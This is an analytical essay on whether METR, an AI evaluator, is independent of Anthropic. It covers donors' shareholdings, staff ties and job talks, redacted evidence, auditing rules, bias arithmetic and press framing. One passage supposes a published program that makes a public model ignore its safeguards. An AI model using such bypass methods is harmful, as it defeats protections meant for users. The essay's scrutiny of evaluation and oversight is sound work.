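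1. **Anthropic shares to Good Ventures.** By Bass's account, the foundation's Anthropic stock rose from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, when it made up most of the portfolio. These are a critic's figures. American foundations have to list their investments in annual tax returns, which can confirm a value at the end of a year but not one from the middle of 2026.
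2. **Good Ventures to Coefficient Giving.** Gyges gave no amount for what Anthropic's investors give Coefficient.
3. **Coefficient Giving to RAND.** Gyges gave no amount for Coefficient's grant to the RAND programme either, and did not know its terms.
4. **RAND to METR.** The RAND programme gave METR $10 million.

Critics have therefore given figures for both ends of the funding path but not for the middle. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August, it makes up about 14 per cent of them. METR's donor list does not settle the matter. It gives no amounts and names neither RAND nor Coefficient, but it ends with "many others", and METR's confidentiality policy covers funding information.

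The important missing document is the agreement between Coefficient and RAND. Coefficient is effectively METR's donor if it chose METR or had to approve it, but it had much less influence if RAND chose METR from a field of applicants. Gyges's suspicion rested on a guess that the agreement's terms left only a few plausible recipients, perhaps only one.

Anthropic's investors also have more direct ties to METR, which do not depend on a suspicion about RAND. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and listed Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among the others. METR thanks Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, and acknowledges recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Tallinn. The investors may have sold their shares since 2021, and without amounts we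 cannot tell how much METR relies on either source. METR could clear up both points by asking its donors and publishing the answers.

Because a foundation holds the Good Ventures shares, Moskovitz cannot spend the gains on himself, so his personal interest in Anthropic's success is smaller than it would be if the $7.7 billion were his own. But the foundation can give away more if Anthropic does well, which benefits the organisations that hope for its grants. The money also reaches well beyond evaluators. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, an academic paper that maps the field, acknowledges support from Good Ventures.

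Auditing has no rule about donations from a client's shareholders, because auditors are not funded by donations. The nearest SEC rules restrict an auditor's loans from, and business with, shareholders who have significant influence over the client. Accountants usually presume such influence at 20 per cent of the voting shares. Gyges called Anthropic a trillion-dollar business, and at that valuation Good Ventures' $7.7 billion stake is less than 1 per cent, so Good Ventures would probably fall outside those rules. The SEC's general standard is stricter because it has no threshold, and a reasonable investor might well doubt the independence of an auditor who depended on gifts from the client's shareholders. How much doubt is reasonable would depend on how large the gifts were and how easily the auditor could replace them.

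METR's thought experiment covers staff, not donors, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 lets donors' stakes in AI companies go undisclosed. METR's rule against donations from AI company employees doesn't address those stakes either. It bars an Anthropic engineer with a small shareholding from giving METR $100 but allows funding from a foundation with billions of dollars in Anthropic stock. METR has some reason to be stricter with employees, since a company could use them to pass money to its evaluator. But if the worry is that a donor wants the company to prosper, the foundation has much more at stake than the engineer.

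### Family and friends

The accountants' rules that Gyges invoked against METR's social ties are a little narrower than the essay suggested. The SEC's specific prohibitions cover spouses, partners equivalent to spouses, parents, children and siblings, and for most of these relatives the prohibition depends on whether they have a role in the client's accounts or oversee the accounts. Friends and former partners come under the general standard. The international code likewise requires a firm to assess close personal relationships but doesn't ban them all. An auditor could therefore have a friend in the client's marketing department, but a friendship with the finance director would be a problem. In AI, the equivalent of the finance director would be someone responsible for the safety claims that METR is checking.

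METR's disclosure is not detailed enough for readers to apply this distinction. Its thought experiment depends on imagining "the full details" of each conflict and what the person contributed, but readers learn only that "some" staff have ties to "employees of AI companies". Few people want their employer to publish a list of their friends and former partners, which is a decent reason to withhold the details. METR could still say how many people on an assessment had close ties to the company being assessed, and whether any of those ties were to people whose work they were judging.

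The marriage in the Hugging Face investigation is easier to assess because the details are public. SEC rules would disqualify an auditor whose spouse sat on the client's board during the audit. METR says the two roles did not overlap, so that rule would not apply. The general standard might still apply if Christiano was already discussing his seat on the board of OpenAI's foundation while his wife was investigating the company.

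Gyges also pointed to a marriage less closely connected to METR. Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient's former chief executive, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR thanked him in some of its early work, but he is not on its staff, and the family rules for auditors don't cover a funder's former chief executive. The marriage is better evidence of how few people run this field than of a conflict of interest in any particular assessment.

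### Past and future jobs

Bak-Coleman's most concrete criticism of METR concerns its November assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the AEF-1 checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, which was correct because the evaluator did not yet work there. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own report, so METR had disclosed the conflict even though the checklist had no question about it.

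That satisfies the general duty in section 2.4, and it also satisfies METR's own policy if METR could not reasonably have avoided the conflict. It would probably not satisfy an audit regulator. Under the international code, audit staff must tell their firm when they start negotiating a job with a client, and a common remedy is to take them off the audit. A job offer gives someone a particularly strong reason to please a company, and one staff member is easier to replace than a donor.

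Bak-Coleman's other METR example is weaker. Tom Cunningham, a member of METR's technical staff who used to work at OpenAI, contributed to METR's report on four companies, including OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his old job. The SEC generally bars auditors from auditing a former employer for any period when they worked there. That rule would not have excluded Cunningham, because METR's assessment covered February and March 2026, and the note Bak-Coleman cites for his departure is from September 2025. It would be different if Cunningham had kept OpenAI shares, but Bak-Coleman offers no evidence on whether he did.

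Bak-Coleman prefers the broader rule that scientific journals use. *PNAS*, for example, requires authors to declare competing interests from the 48 months before they submit a paper. Under a rule like that, METR would have had to disclose Cunningham's old job but could still have used his knowledge of the company. This seems the better model for evaluators, because a field of a few hundred people cannot easily do without everyone who has worked at an AI company, and adding a line to a checklist takes very little effort.

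### Dependence on future access

Nearly every evaluator that works with a company's unreleased models needs that company to invite it back. METR wrote in its report on the four companies that this affected its conduct, for example by making it reluctant to contest redactions. It also tried not to prompt striking comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, which are among the things the public would most like to see.

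Auditors face similar pressure because clients can replace them. The international code lists the threat of dismissal over a disagreement as a form of intimidation. But the law limits what a company gains by carrying out the threat. A listed American company that dismisses its auditor must announce the dismissal within four business days and describe any recent disagreements about the accounts. The auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with that description, and the company still has to find another auditor. In METR's exercise, by contrast, a company could have left without anyone knowing it had taken part.

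METR obtained better terms for its November assessment of Anthropic. It had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Such terms make it harder for Anthropic to hide bad news in a particular report, but they do not entitle METR to conduct another assessment.

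METR's conflict-of-interest policy for staff does little to address dependence on access, because the whole organisation needs access. AEF-1 does little either, because it applies to one evaluation at a time. Adan and colleagues similarly describe it as presupposing an evaluator that already has enough access to be worth assessing. Anthropic's own conditions are stricter, requiring evaluators that do not depend on it financially or operationally, but METR cannot assess Anthropic's internal systems without Anthropic's cooperation. Read literally, the conditions would exclude every embedded evaluator until a law guaranteed its access.

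### Bak-Coleman's imagined evaluator

Bak-Coleman invented a case to show how much AEF-1 permits. Raggedy Ann and Raggedy Andy, siblings from American children's books, start an AI company called "Andythropic", in which their father invests. Andy gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluator with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating Andythropic, Ann offers him a job there at four times his salary, with equity to match what he gave up. Andy also fears losing future evaluations if his report is harsh. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. Bak-Coleman claims that no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

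He is largely right about the clauses he quotes. Andy no longer works for the company, so he can truthfully answer "No" about simultaneous employment, and the question does not cover pending offers. The family provision seems to cover shares held by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant, but not a sister. Money from the father's charity would not breach section 2.2, because the charity is not the company, unless the father also controlled Andythropic.

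But Andy would still violate AEF-1 if he kept quiet. Section 2.4 requires him to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and his sister's shares and job offer are plainly relevant. Bak-Coleman's wording allows for this, since he refers only to specific questions on the checklist. His broader claim, that AEF-1 makes captured evaluations look independent, also assumes that evaluators will answer only the listed questions. METR's disclosure of the job talks is a counterexample, but the omission of Cunningham's earlier job from the checklist is some evidence for the assumption.

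If Andy did disclose everything, AEF-1 would apparently let him go ahead, which is a more serious weakness than the gaps in the checklist. The SEC would stop him whatever he disclosed, because it bars an auditor whose sibling controls the client or owns more than 5 per cent of its shares. Ann almost certainly would, as a founder who holds both founders' stakes. The Forum's later open letter comes closer to the SEC's position, because its signatories wanted evaluators to mitigate conflicts as well as disclose them, and to refuse any reward that depends on their findings. The letter would exclude Andy if the job offer was conditional on a good report, but Ann might be careful never to say that it was.

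Bak-Coleman also found that Section 2.2 forbids the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but would not by itself stop a rival from doing so. His example is Goodfire, an embedded evaluator at OpenAI that received investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still has that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could keep evaluating OpenAI. He acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are stricter about rivals. They let an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer discuss a guideline but not vote on the recommendations that those ties affect.

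He also complains that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages, while the equivalent policy for medical journals takes about one, and that AEF-1 ignores existing research on conflicts of interest. The length comparison is a little unfair, since much of AEF-1 covers access, resources and methods. The complaint about research is stronger, because journals and medical bodies had already solved several of the problems he identifies. The Forum could copy their solutions by asking about jobs in the past four years, current job talks, relatives beyond the immediate household and donors' shares in AI companies. It could also list a few ties that exclude a person from an evaluation even after disclosure. It cannot fix Andy's fear of losing future work this way, because only the companies or the law can give an evaluator a right to return.

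## When an objection about funding is a good argument

Andy's conflict of interest is a reason to suspect his favourable report on his sister's company, but the report could still be correct, and someone with no ties to the company might have made more mistakes. Critics therefore need a further step to get from METR's donors to a conclusion about its findings. Philosophers have studied that step closely because it resembles a well-known fallacy.

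### Attacking the arguer

An ad hominem argument targets the person who makes a claim instead of the claim itself. Logic textbooks long treated this simply as a mistake. The philosopher Douglas Walton thought such arguments were usually fallacious but could be legitimate when the criticism of the person bore on the point at issue, according to a Scientific American article about his book *Media Argumentation*. Bondy (2015), in *Virtues, Evidence, and Ad Hominem Arguments*, argued that an ordinary view of evidence is enough to explain the legitimate cases, roughly because some facts about a speaker are evidence about whether to believe what the speaker says.

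Two of the forms Walton distinguished matter here. In the circumstantial form, the critic points to a clash between what the arguer says and does. A standard example is a parent who smokes while telling a child not to. The child can fairly call the parent a hypocrite, but smoking is still unhealthy. In the bias form, the critic says that the arguer stands to gain from a conclusion and so is less likely to have weighed the evidence fairly.

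Gyges's complaint about free tokens took something like the circumstantial form. If accepting them while refusing cash is inconsistent, METR should describe its independence more modestly, but that wouldn't make its test results less accurate. Bass relied on the bias form, because a reason to go easy on Anthropic would affect the findings.

Bass then went further and concluded that nobody can trust METR to assess Anthropic's models, or AI in general. *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton, 1993) discusses attacks of this kind, in which a critic cites people's situation to claim that they should not take a certain view or make a certain criticism at all. This is a much stronger claim than the claim of bias, because it implies that there is no reason to read METR's next report. A donor's shares can justify reading the report with more care, but it would take far more to justify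 ignoring it.

How much extra care is reasonable depends on whether readers can check the evidence. Suppose METR publishes a short program and says that it makes a public model ignore its safeguards. Anyone with an account can test that claim by running the program, so METR's donors are irrelevant. Now suppose METR writes that it has seen confidential figures inside a company and concluded from them that the risk is low. Readers can't check the figures and must rely mostly on METR's judgment, so it is reasonable to ask whether METR has a financial interest in the conclusion, as a court would ask about a witness.

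Most evaluations fall somewhere between these cases. Even when readers can repeat every published test, they cannot see which tests the evaluator decided not to run, so bias could still affect the choice of tests. Most readers will never repeat a test themselves. They assume that a rival or a sceptic would probably do so and report any problems, which is reasonable only when such people have the access they need.

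### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 contains claims of both kinds. It examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and development, which matters because AI that accelerates AI research could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared safeguards.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the team saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the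 models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

The main statistical evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, such as the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included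 models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because the earlier scores for Anthropic were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR also looked for the cause of the acceleration, and was confident that it was not faster growth in the computing power used to train models. Its best guess was that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but it called this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about it, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR sensibly gave this little weight, since a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may have to wait just as long for a training run to finish.

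Readers are in a fairly good position to dispute the figure of 1.9, because METR told them which index it used, how wide the uncertainty was and which choices would have produced a lower number. A sceptic who prefers 1.4 can argue for it without mentioning METR's donors. The 80 per cent figure is much harder to dispute, because the most direct evidence is missing. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) lists detailed estimates of AI's contribution to model development among the redacted material, along with data on algorithmic improvements, intermediate measures from training and projections about future systems.

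METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It therefore had to interpret the evidence as well as report it, and readers can't check either step. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Critics are entitled to ask about METR's funding when they assess this part of its work.

Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check but protected details that could show other labs how to go faster. A committee of the British House of Commons later asked about the missing material. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report, and called the loss of verification "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

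The reason for the redactions is plausible, and even people who want AI companies to slow down might agree with it. But protecting Anthropic's secrets this way also hurts METR. Outsiders cannot assess the withheld evidence, so they have more reason to argue about METR instead, and METR cannot respond by showing them what it saw.

Some doubts about the assessment have nothing to do with METR's funding. Anthropic turned down some of METR's requests for data, and METR could not search the company's systems freely. In September, METR (2026) had assessed another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, mainly from information that Anthropic provided: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR's own tests were a small supplement. A company could mislead even an impartial evaluator by choosing what to provide, so replacing METR's donors would not remove this risk.

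### Which findings were unwelcome

Supporters of METR can point to parts of the November assessment that Anthropic probably did not welcome. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its best estimate was slightly under two and, if anything, probably too high, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

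METR published a second document on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also revealed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. This disclosure is awkward for a company that presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, though it isn't evidence that the division was bad, because METR had not reached a conclusion on that.

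The headline finding is harder to classify. White wrote that Anthropic "broadly" agreed with METR's conclusions, and Amodei had already argued in September that AI was speeding up the development of AI. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and news that its models were improving twice as fast as before would alarm some investors but delight others. The finding may therefore be welcome to the company even though it worries people who care about safety, so we should not count it as proof of METR's courage.

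### How much difference a bias makes

To see how far a reader should discount an evaluator's reports, suppose the evaluator examines 200 AI systems, 100 safe and 100 unsafe, and rates each "low risk" or "high risk". Before the rating, any one system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe.

An unbiased evaluator makes some mistakes, reporting "low risk" for 90 of the safe systems and 20 of the unsafe ones. Of these 110 reports, 90 are correct, so a system with such a report has a 90/110, or about 82 per cent, chance of being safe.

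An evaluator biased towards the company reports "low risk" for 95 of the safe systems and 60 of the unsafe ones, so 95 of its 155 "low risk" reports are correct, or about 61 per cent. Such a report raises the chance that a system is safe by 11 percentage points, from 50 per cent, instead of the 32 points it would without the bias. The bias removes about two-thirds of the report's value, but even if critics are completely right about the bias, the report is still worth something.

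A "high risk" verdict, by contrast, is equally strong evidence from either evaluator. The unbiased evaluator gives this verdict to 10 safe systems and 80 unsafe ones, and the biased evaluator gives it to 5 safe systems and 40 unsafe ones. In both cases, the verdict is eight times as likely for an unsafe system as for a safe one, which is a likelihood ratio of 8. If the odds are even at the start, the verdict raises the chance that the system is unsafe to 8/9, or about 89 per cent.

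The two ratios are equal because I chose numbers in which the bias suppresses half of all warnings, whether or not they are justified. Real biases may change the ratio. An evaluator that warned only when the evidence was overwhelming would have a ratio above 8, so its warnings would deserve more attention than an unbiased evaluator's. An evaluator that reported false alarms freely but hid well-founded warnings would have a lower ratio. Still, if someone has a motive to reassure us, we should usually discount their reassurance much more than their warnings.

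A critic may also think that METR is too alarmist. Suppose a third evaluator is biased in that direction, and reports "low risk" for only 45 of the safe systems and 10 of the unsafe ones. The lesson is then reversed:

| Evaluator | "Low risk" reports for 100 safe systems | "Low risk" reports for 100 unsafe systems | Chance of safety after "low risk" | Chance of danger after "high risk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
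| Unbiased | 90 | 20 | 82% | 89% |
| Biased towards the company | 95 | 60 | 61% | 89% |
| Biased towards alarm | 45 | 10 | 82% | 62% |

If an evaluator is biased toward alarm, readers can be as confident in its "low risk" reports as in those of an unbiased evaluator, but they should discount its warnings. We therefore can't decide how to treat METR's findings from the claim that it is biased alone. We also need to know the direction of the bias, and once a critic specifies it, roughly half of the possible verdicts keep most of their value.

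Readers usually don't know whether an evaluator is biased. Suppose they think it is equally likely to be unbiased or to favour the company. In the first two rows of the table combined, 185 of 265 "low risk" reports are correct, or about 70 per cent. An honest evaluator in this position loses 12 percentage points of readers' confidence through no fault in its work. It cannot recover them by being more careful, because readers cannot see the care. Evaluators therefore have a practical reason to remove even ties that have never influenced them.

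### Can METR be biased in both directions?

Bass accuses METR of both biases, since he thinks it protects Anthropic and profits from "AI doom". On a single question, such as whether Anthropic's safeguards work, the first motive favours the verdict "low risk" and the second favours "high risk".

Both biases could operate at once if they affected different questions. An evaluator might exaggerate the dangers of AI but go easy on Anthropic, perhaps by describing its models as frighteningly powerful but in responsible hands. Bass suggests something like this when he says that safety organisations create hype for Anthropic's models. The accusation is coherent, and at first sight the November findings fit it fairly well, because METR wrote that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low.

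However, an honest evaluator would have written the same thing if it were true. METR's remarks about the early warning threshold and the August wording fit the accusation less well, because they suggest that Anthropic was too relaxed about its own research. Bass could reply that these remarks are part of the alarm. But if he explains every reassurance by the donors' shares and every warning by the business of doom, no finding could count against his theory, so METR's findings can't count in its favour either. He would need other evidence, such as a different conclusion from an evaluator without METR's ties who looked at the same data.

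The incentive to raise alarm deserves more attention than METR's other critics have given it. Many of the people who fund AI safety work do so because they think AI is dangerous. An evaluator that kept finding nothing to worry about might have trouble persuading them to renew their grants, even if they owned no Anthropic stock. This worry seems at least as natural as the one about bias towards Anthropic.

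### Does money change findings?

The evaluators in the example are invented, and their bias is assumed. In fields other than AI, researchers have studied whether money actually changes what experts report.

The best experiment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For two years, the researchers placed a random selection of plants under a different system. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. The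 auditors' reports became much more truthful, and far fewer falsely showed that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

This is strong evidence, since the researchers assigned the plants at random and could compare the auditors' readings with independent ones. It shows that experts will misreport on a large scale when the organisation they are checking chooses and pays them. But METR's donors, unlike the Gujarat plants, are not the subject of the assessments they pay for.

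Anthropic resembles the plants more closely than the donors do. It chooses its evaluators and can decline to invite them back, even though it does not pay METR. The trial therefore supports the worry about future access more than the worry about Good Ventures' shares. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because the researchers changed several things at once. The repeated measurements alone may have produced much of it. In METR's case, the equivalent of a repeated measurement would be for Anthropic to let a second organisation read the redacted evidence.

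There is more evidence from medicine. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated a review for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical research. The review compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness about 27 per cent more often, and favourable overall conclusions about 34 per cent more often. Their conclusions also matched their results less often. But they did not generally score worse on standard measures of methodological quality.

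The last two findings matter most for METR. If sponsored studies look as rigorous as others but are more favourable, a reader cannot rule out bias by checking that an evaluator's methods are sound. And if the studies' conclusions don't match their results, some of the bias enters when researchers interpret their evidence. Interpretation is the part of METR's November assessment that outsiders are least able to check.

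The comparison is weaker in other ways. Lundh and colleagues compared existing studies rather than assigning sponsors at random, so part of the difference may exist because companies sponsor trials of products they already expect to do well. A drug company that pays for a trial also often helps to design it and analyse the data. No one has shown that METR's donors do either. A closer medical parallel would be a trial funded by a charity that holds a small part of its endowment in the manufacturer's shares, but neither the review nor the Gujarat trial examined that kind of funding.

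Both studies give us reason to take METR's incentives seriously, but neither shows how large the effect of a donor's shares would be. I expect it to be considerably smaller than the effect of direct payment, because the donor gains little from any one finding and METR's staff benefit from the donor's profits only if those profits turn into grants.

### What METR's record can prove

METR could respond that it has repeatedly criticised Anthropic in public. For example, Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, and METR wrote in its review that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR objected to the small sample and the wording of a survey of Anthropic's staff, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. An evaluator that was only trying to please its host would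 be very unlikely to mention this.

But METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. It did much the same in November, when it criticised the August report but accepted that the catastrophic risk was low. In terms of the example, both are "low risk" verdicts accompanied by criticism, the kind a suspicious reader would discount. They may well be correct, but a sceptic can still say that an evaluator risks less by criticising a company's reasoning than by rejecting its conclusion.

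A clear "high risk" verdict would be better evidence. Suppose again that a reader thinks an evaluator is equally likely to be unbiased or to favour the company. The unbiased evaluator reports "high risk" for 90 of the 200 systems, and the biased one for 45. One such report raises the chance that the evaluator is unbiased from 50 to 67 per cent, and a second, on an unrelated system, raises it to 80 per cent.

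The same record would hurt METR with critics who suspect it of alarmism. The alarmist evaluator reports "high risk" for 145 of the 200 systems, so each warning also raises the probability that METR is alarmist. METR cannot use a list of warnings to answer both accusations. It would have to show that its warnings and reassurances were accurate, which requires an independent way to find out the truth, as the researchers had in Gujarat.

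The published record may also be incomplete. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes to the wording and method after hearing Anthropic's comments. That is to Anthropic's credit, but outsiders cannot know how many other reviews a company with a veto might have stopped. The terms were looser still for Claude Mythos 5.1, where Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. The November assessment is better evidence of METR's independence, because Anthropic could remove only non-public information and METR could disclose any removals.

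METR's handling of one employee's conflict of interest is also mildly reassuring. The employee, who had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and a colleague without the same conflict reviewed the employee's work. Such a review protects against one person's bias but less so against a bias the whole organisation shares, since the colleague has the same donors and the same need for future access.

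An evaluator with different funders could test for a shared bias if Anthropic let it read the same unredacted evidence. If it also attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, METR's donors would be a much weaker reason to doubt that finding. If it attributed 30 per cent, METR might still be right, but the two organisations would have a specific disagreement to explain, and could do so without discussing their funding.

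## How a debate about outside checks becomes a debate about the checker

A second opinion on the redacted evidence would turn attention back to Anthropic. METR has reason to fear a topic shift in the opposite direction, in which public debate moves from whether outsiders should examine AI companies, and with what powers, to who METR's donors are.

The dilemma's third premise is that attention to the evaluator crowds out the wider question of outside checks. A rise in criticism of the evaluator is not enough to show this. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles about AI oversight in a month, 80 on outside checks and 20 on one evaluator. After an attack on the evaluator, they publish 80 on outside checks and 120 on the evaluator. The share about outside checks has halved, from 80 to 40 per cent, but readers can still find just as many of those articles. If the newspapers had instead published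 30 on outside checks and 70 on the evaluator, one subject would have displaced the other. The premise needs evidence of something like this second pattern.

Even that pattern would not show that the attack caused the change, because interest in oversight might have faded anyway. A researcher would need a comparison, such as coverage in a country where nobody had attacked an evaluator. It would be even harder to show that the evaluator's reply caused the change, because METR's president answered two days after Bass's post, and any effect of the answer would be difficult to separate from the effect of the attack. Legislators' actions are better evidence than press coverage. If legislators dropped a bill on outside evaluation and gave METR's donors as the reason, that would show that the shift in topic had affected policy.

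AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed private organisations to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has gone further and created a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five such organisations. A California bill that would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits failed. But in September Curi reported a consensus that Washington was unlikely to act quickly, so if the FRONTIER Act stalls, the attacks on METR will not be the obvious explanation.

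### Why a story about people and money travels

Political scientists use the term agenda-setting for the influence of the news on which subjects people think are important. In the classic 1972 study, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most in the 1968 presidential election. The answers closely matched the issues the news media had emphasised, although journalists might have been responding to voters' concerns.

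Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White (2017) dealt with that problem by running an experiment. They persuaded 48 American news outlets, most of them small, to publish articles on the same policy subject, a few outlets at a time, in weeks the researchers chose at random. Over the week, the articles produced extra social media posts on the subject equal to about 63 per cent of a normal day's volume. A handful of small publications can therefore change what people discuss, at least briefly. A newsletter and a few newspaper articles could plausibly change what people discuss about METR in the same way, though King and colleagues did not test whether discussion of a new subject reduces discussion of an old one.

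Framing affects how people understand a subject once they are discussing it. The political scientist Robert Entman defines it as making some aspects of a subject more prominent, in a way that suggests what the problem is, who caused it and what to do about it. A journalist covering METR's team at Anthropic could write about the company's right to redact what the team finds, and readers would probably conclude that someone should limit that right. Another could write about the team's friendships with Anthropic's staff. Both articles would be accurate, but the second would suggest finding a different team.

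Whether a story is about people or rules seems to affect whom its audience blames. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), Shanto Iyengar reported experiments in which participants who watched television news about particular poor people were more inclined to hold poor people responsible for being poor than those who watched news about poverty in general. If AI is similar, readers of an article about METR's staff and donors will tend to blame METR for a problem that any evaluator in its position would have. This is only a reasonable guess, because American television news about poverty is very different from AI evaluation.

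Journalists also have ordinary professional reasons to prefer stories about people. In a 1965 study of foreign news in Norwegian papers, Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge argued that events are more likely to become news if they are negative, involve elites and can be told as the actions of individuals. An article about a billionaire, a marriage and a possible cover-up has all of these qualities, while an article about whether an evaluator may see a model's raw reasoning has none of them and must first explain what raw reasoning is.

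Evidence about evaluators' funding and connections is also easier to get. American foundations publish their tax returns, evaluators list donors, and staff put their old jobs on their websites. This let Bak-Coleman build an interactive map of the field's connections, with each link traceable to a public source. Nobody outside the companies could draw an equivalent map of what each evaluator may see, because most of those terms are in private contracts. In a week, a reporter will therefore find out much more about who pays METR than about what METR can inspect. METR and the companies could reduce this imbalance by publishing their agreements.

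### What people wrote in September

A sample of eight articles and essays from September gives some idea of whether the topic shifted. Four are by critics and journalists already mentioned in connection with the dispute over METR. The other four are about outside examination more generally. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) discusses how policymakers should design it. Krywko asks in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* whether auditors could verify the slowdown Amodei proposed. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, is about what the companies stand to gain from their warnings. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new institution.

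In the table, a piece counts as discussing the evaluator if it questions whether a particular evaluator, such as METR, is fit for the job. A piece about how to keep evaluators independent in general counts as discussing outside checks.

| Date | Source | Question | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September | Bass | Evaluator | A congressional investigation |
| 15 September | Center for Democracy and Technology | Outside checks | Careful design, so that assessments cover the most serious risks |
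| 16 September | Gyges | Both | Government oversight, and auditors with enforceable powers |
| 17 September | Krywko | Outside checks | None of his own; quotes an auditor who wants access to staff and broader expertise |
| 18 September | Curi | Both | None of her own; reports proposals for self-policing, commercial evaluators and mutual review |
| 21 September | Foundation for Freedom Online | Both | Opposes compulsory embedded evaluators |
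| 27 September | ABC News | Outside checks | None of its own; reports the companies' calls for independent testing |
| 28 September | Federation of American Scientists | Outside checks | A clearinghouse to provide accreditation, funding and independence |

Seven of the eight pieces discuss outside checks, and only Bass's is confined to the evaluator and its network. The table omits the New York Post's attack on METR, the Washington Examiner's investigation of AI safety groups' backers, and Karpf's article on who should regulate the industry. If we count the first two as purely about evaluators and Karpf's as about outside checks, eight of the eleven pieces discuss outside checks. On this evidence, space in September's coverage was divided between the two questions, and neither had replaced the other.

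This sample has no articles from before the attacks, so it cannot show whether coverage of outside checks fell or whether the attacks caused any change. It is not a random selection, and it gives a newsletter the same weight as an Associated Press story that many outlets can reprint. It also ignores how much space each article gives to each question. Gyges discussed both questions but devoted most of the essay to METR, and the opening covers METR's friendships in detail without discussing what powers a government inspector should have.

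If Krywko's article had discussed only the checker, it would have left out what an audit requires. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors mainly need access to people. Chiodo also thought an audit team must include every role on the development team, since otherwise nobody on it can check the missing roles. These requirements would apply equally to a government inspector and to METR.

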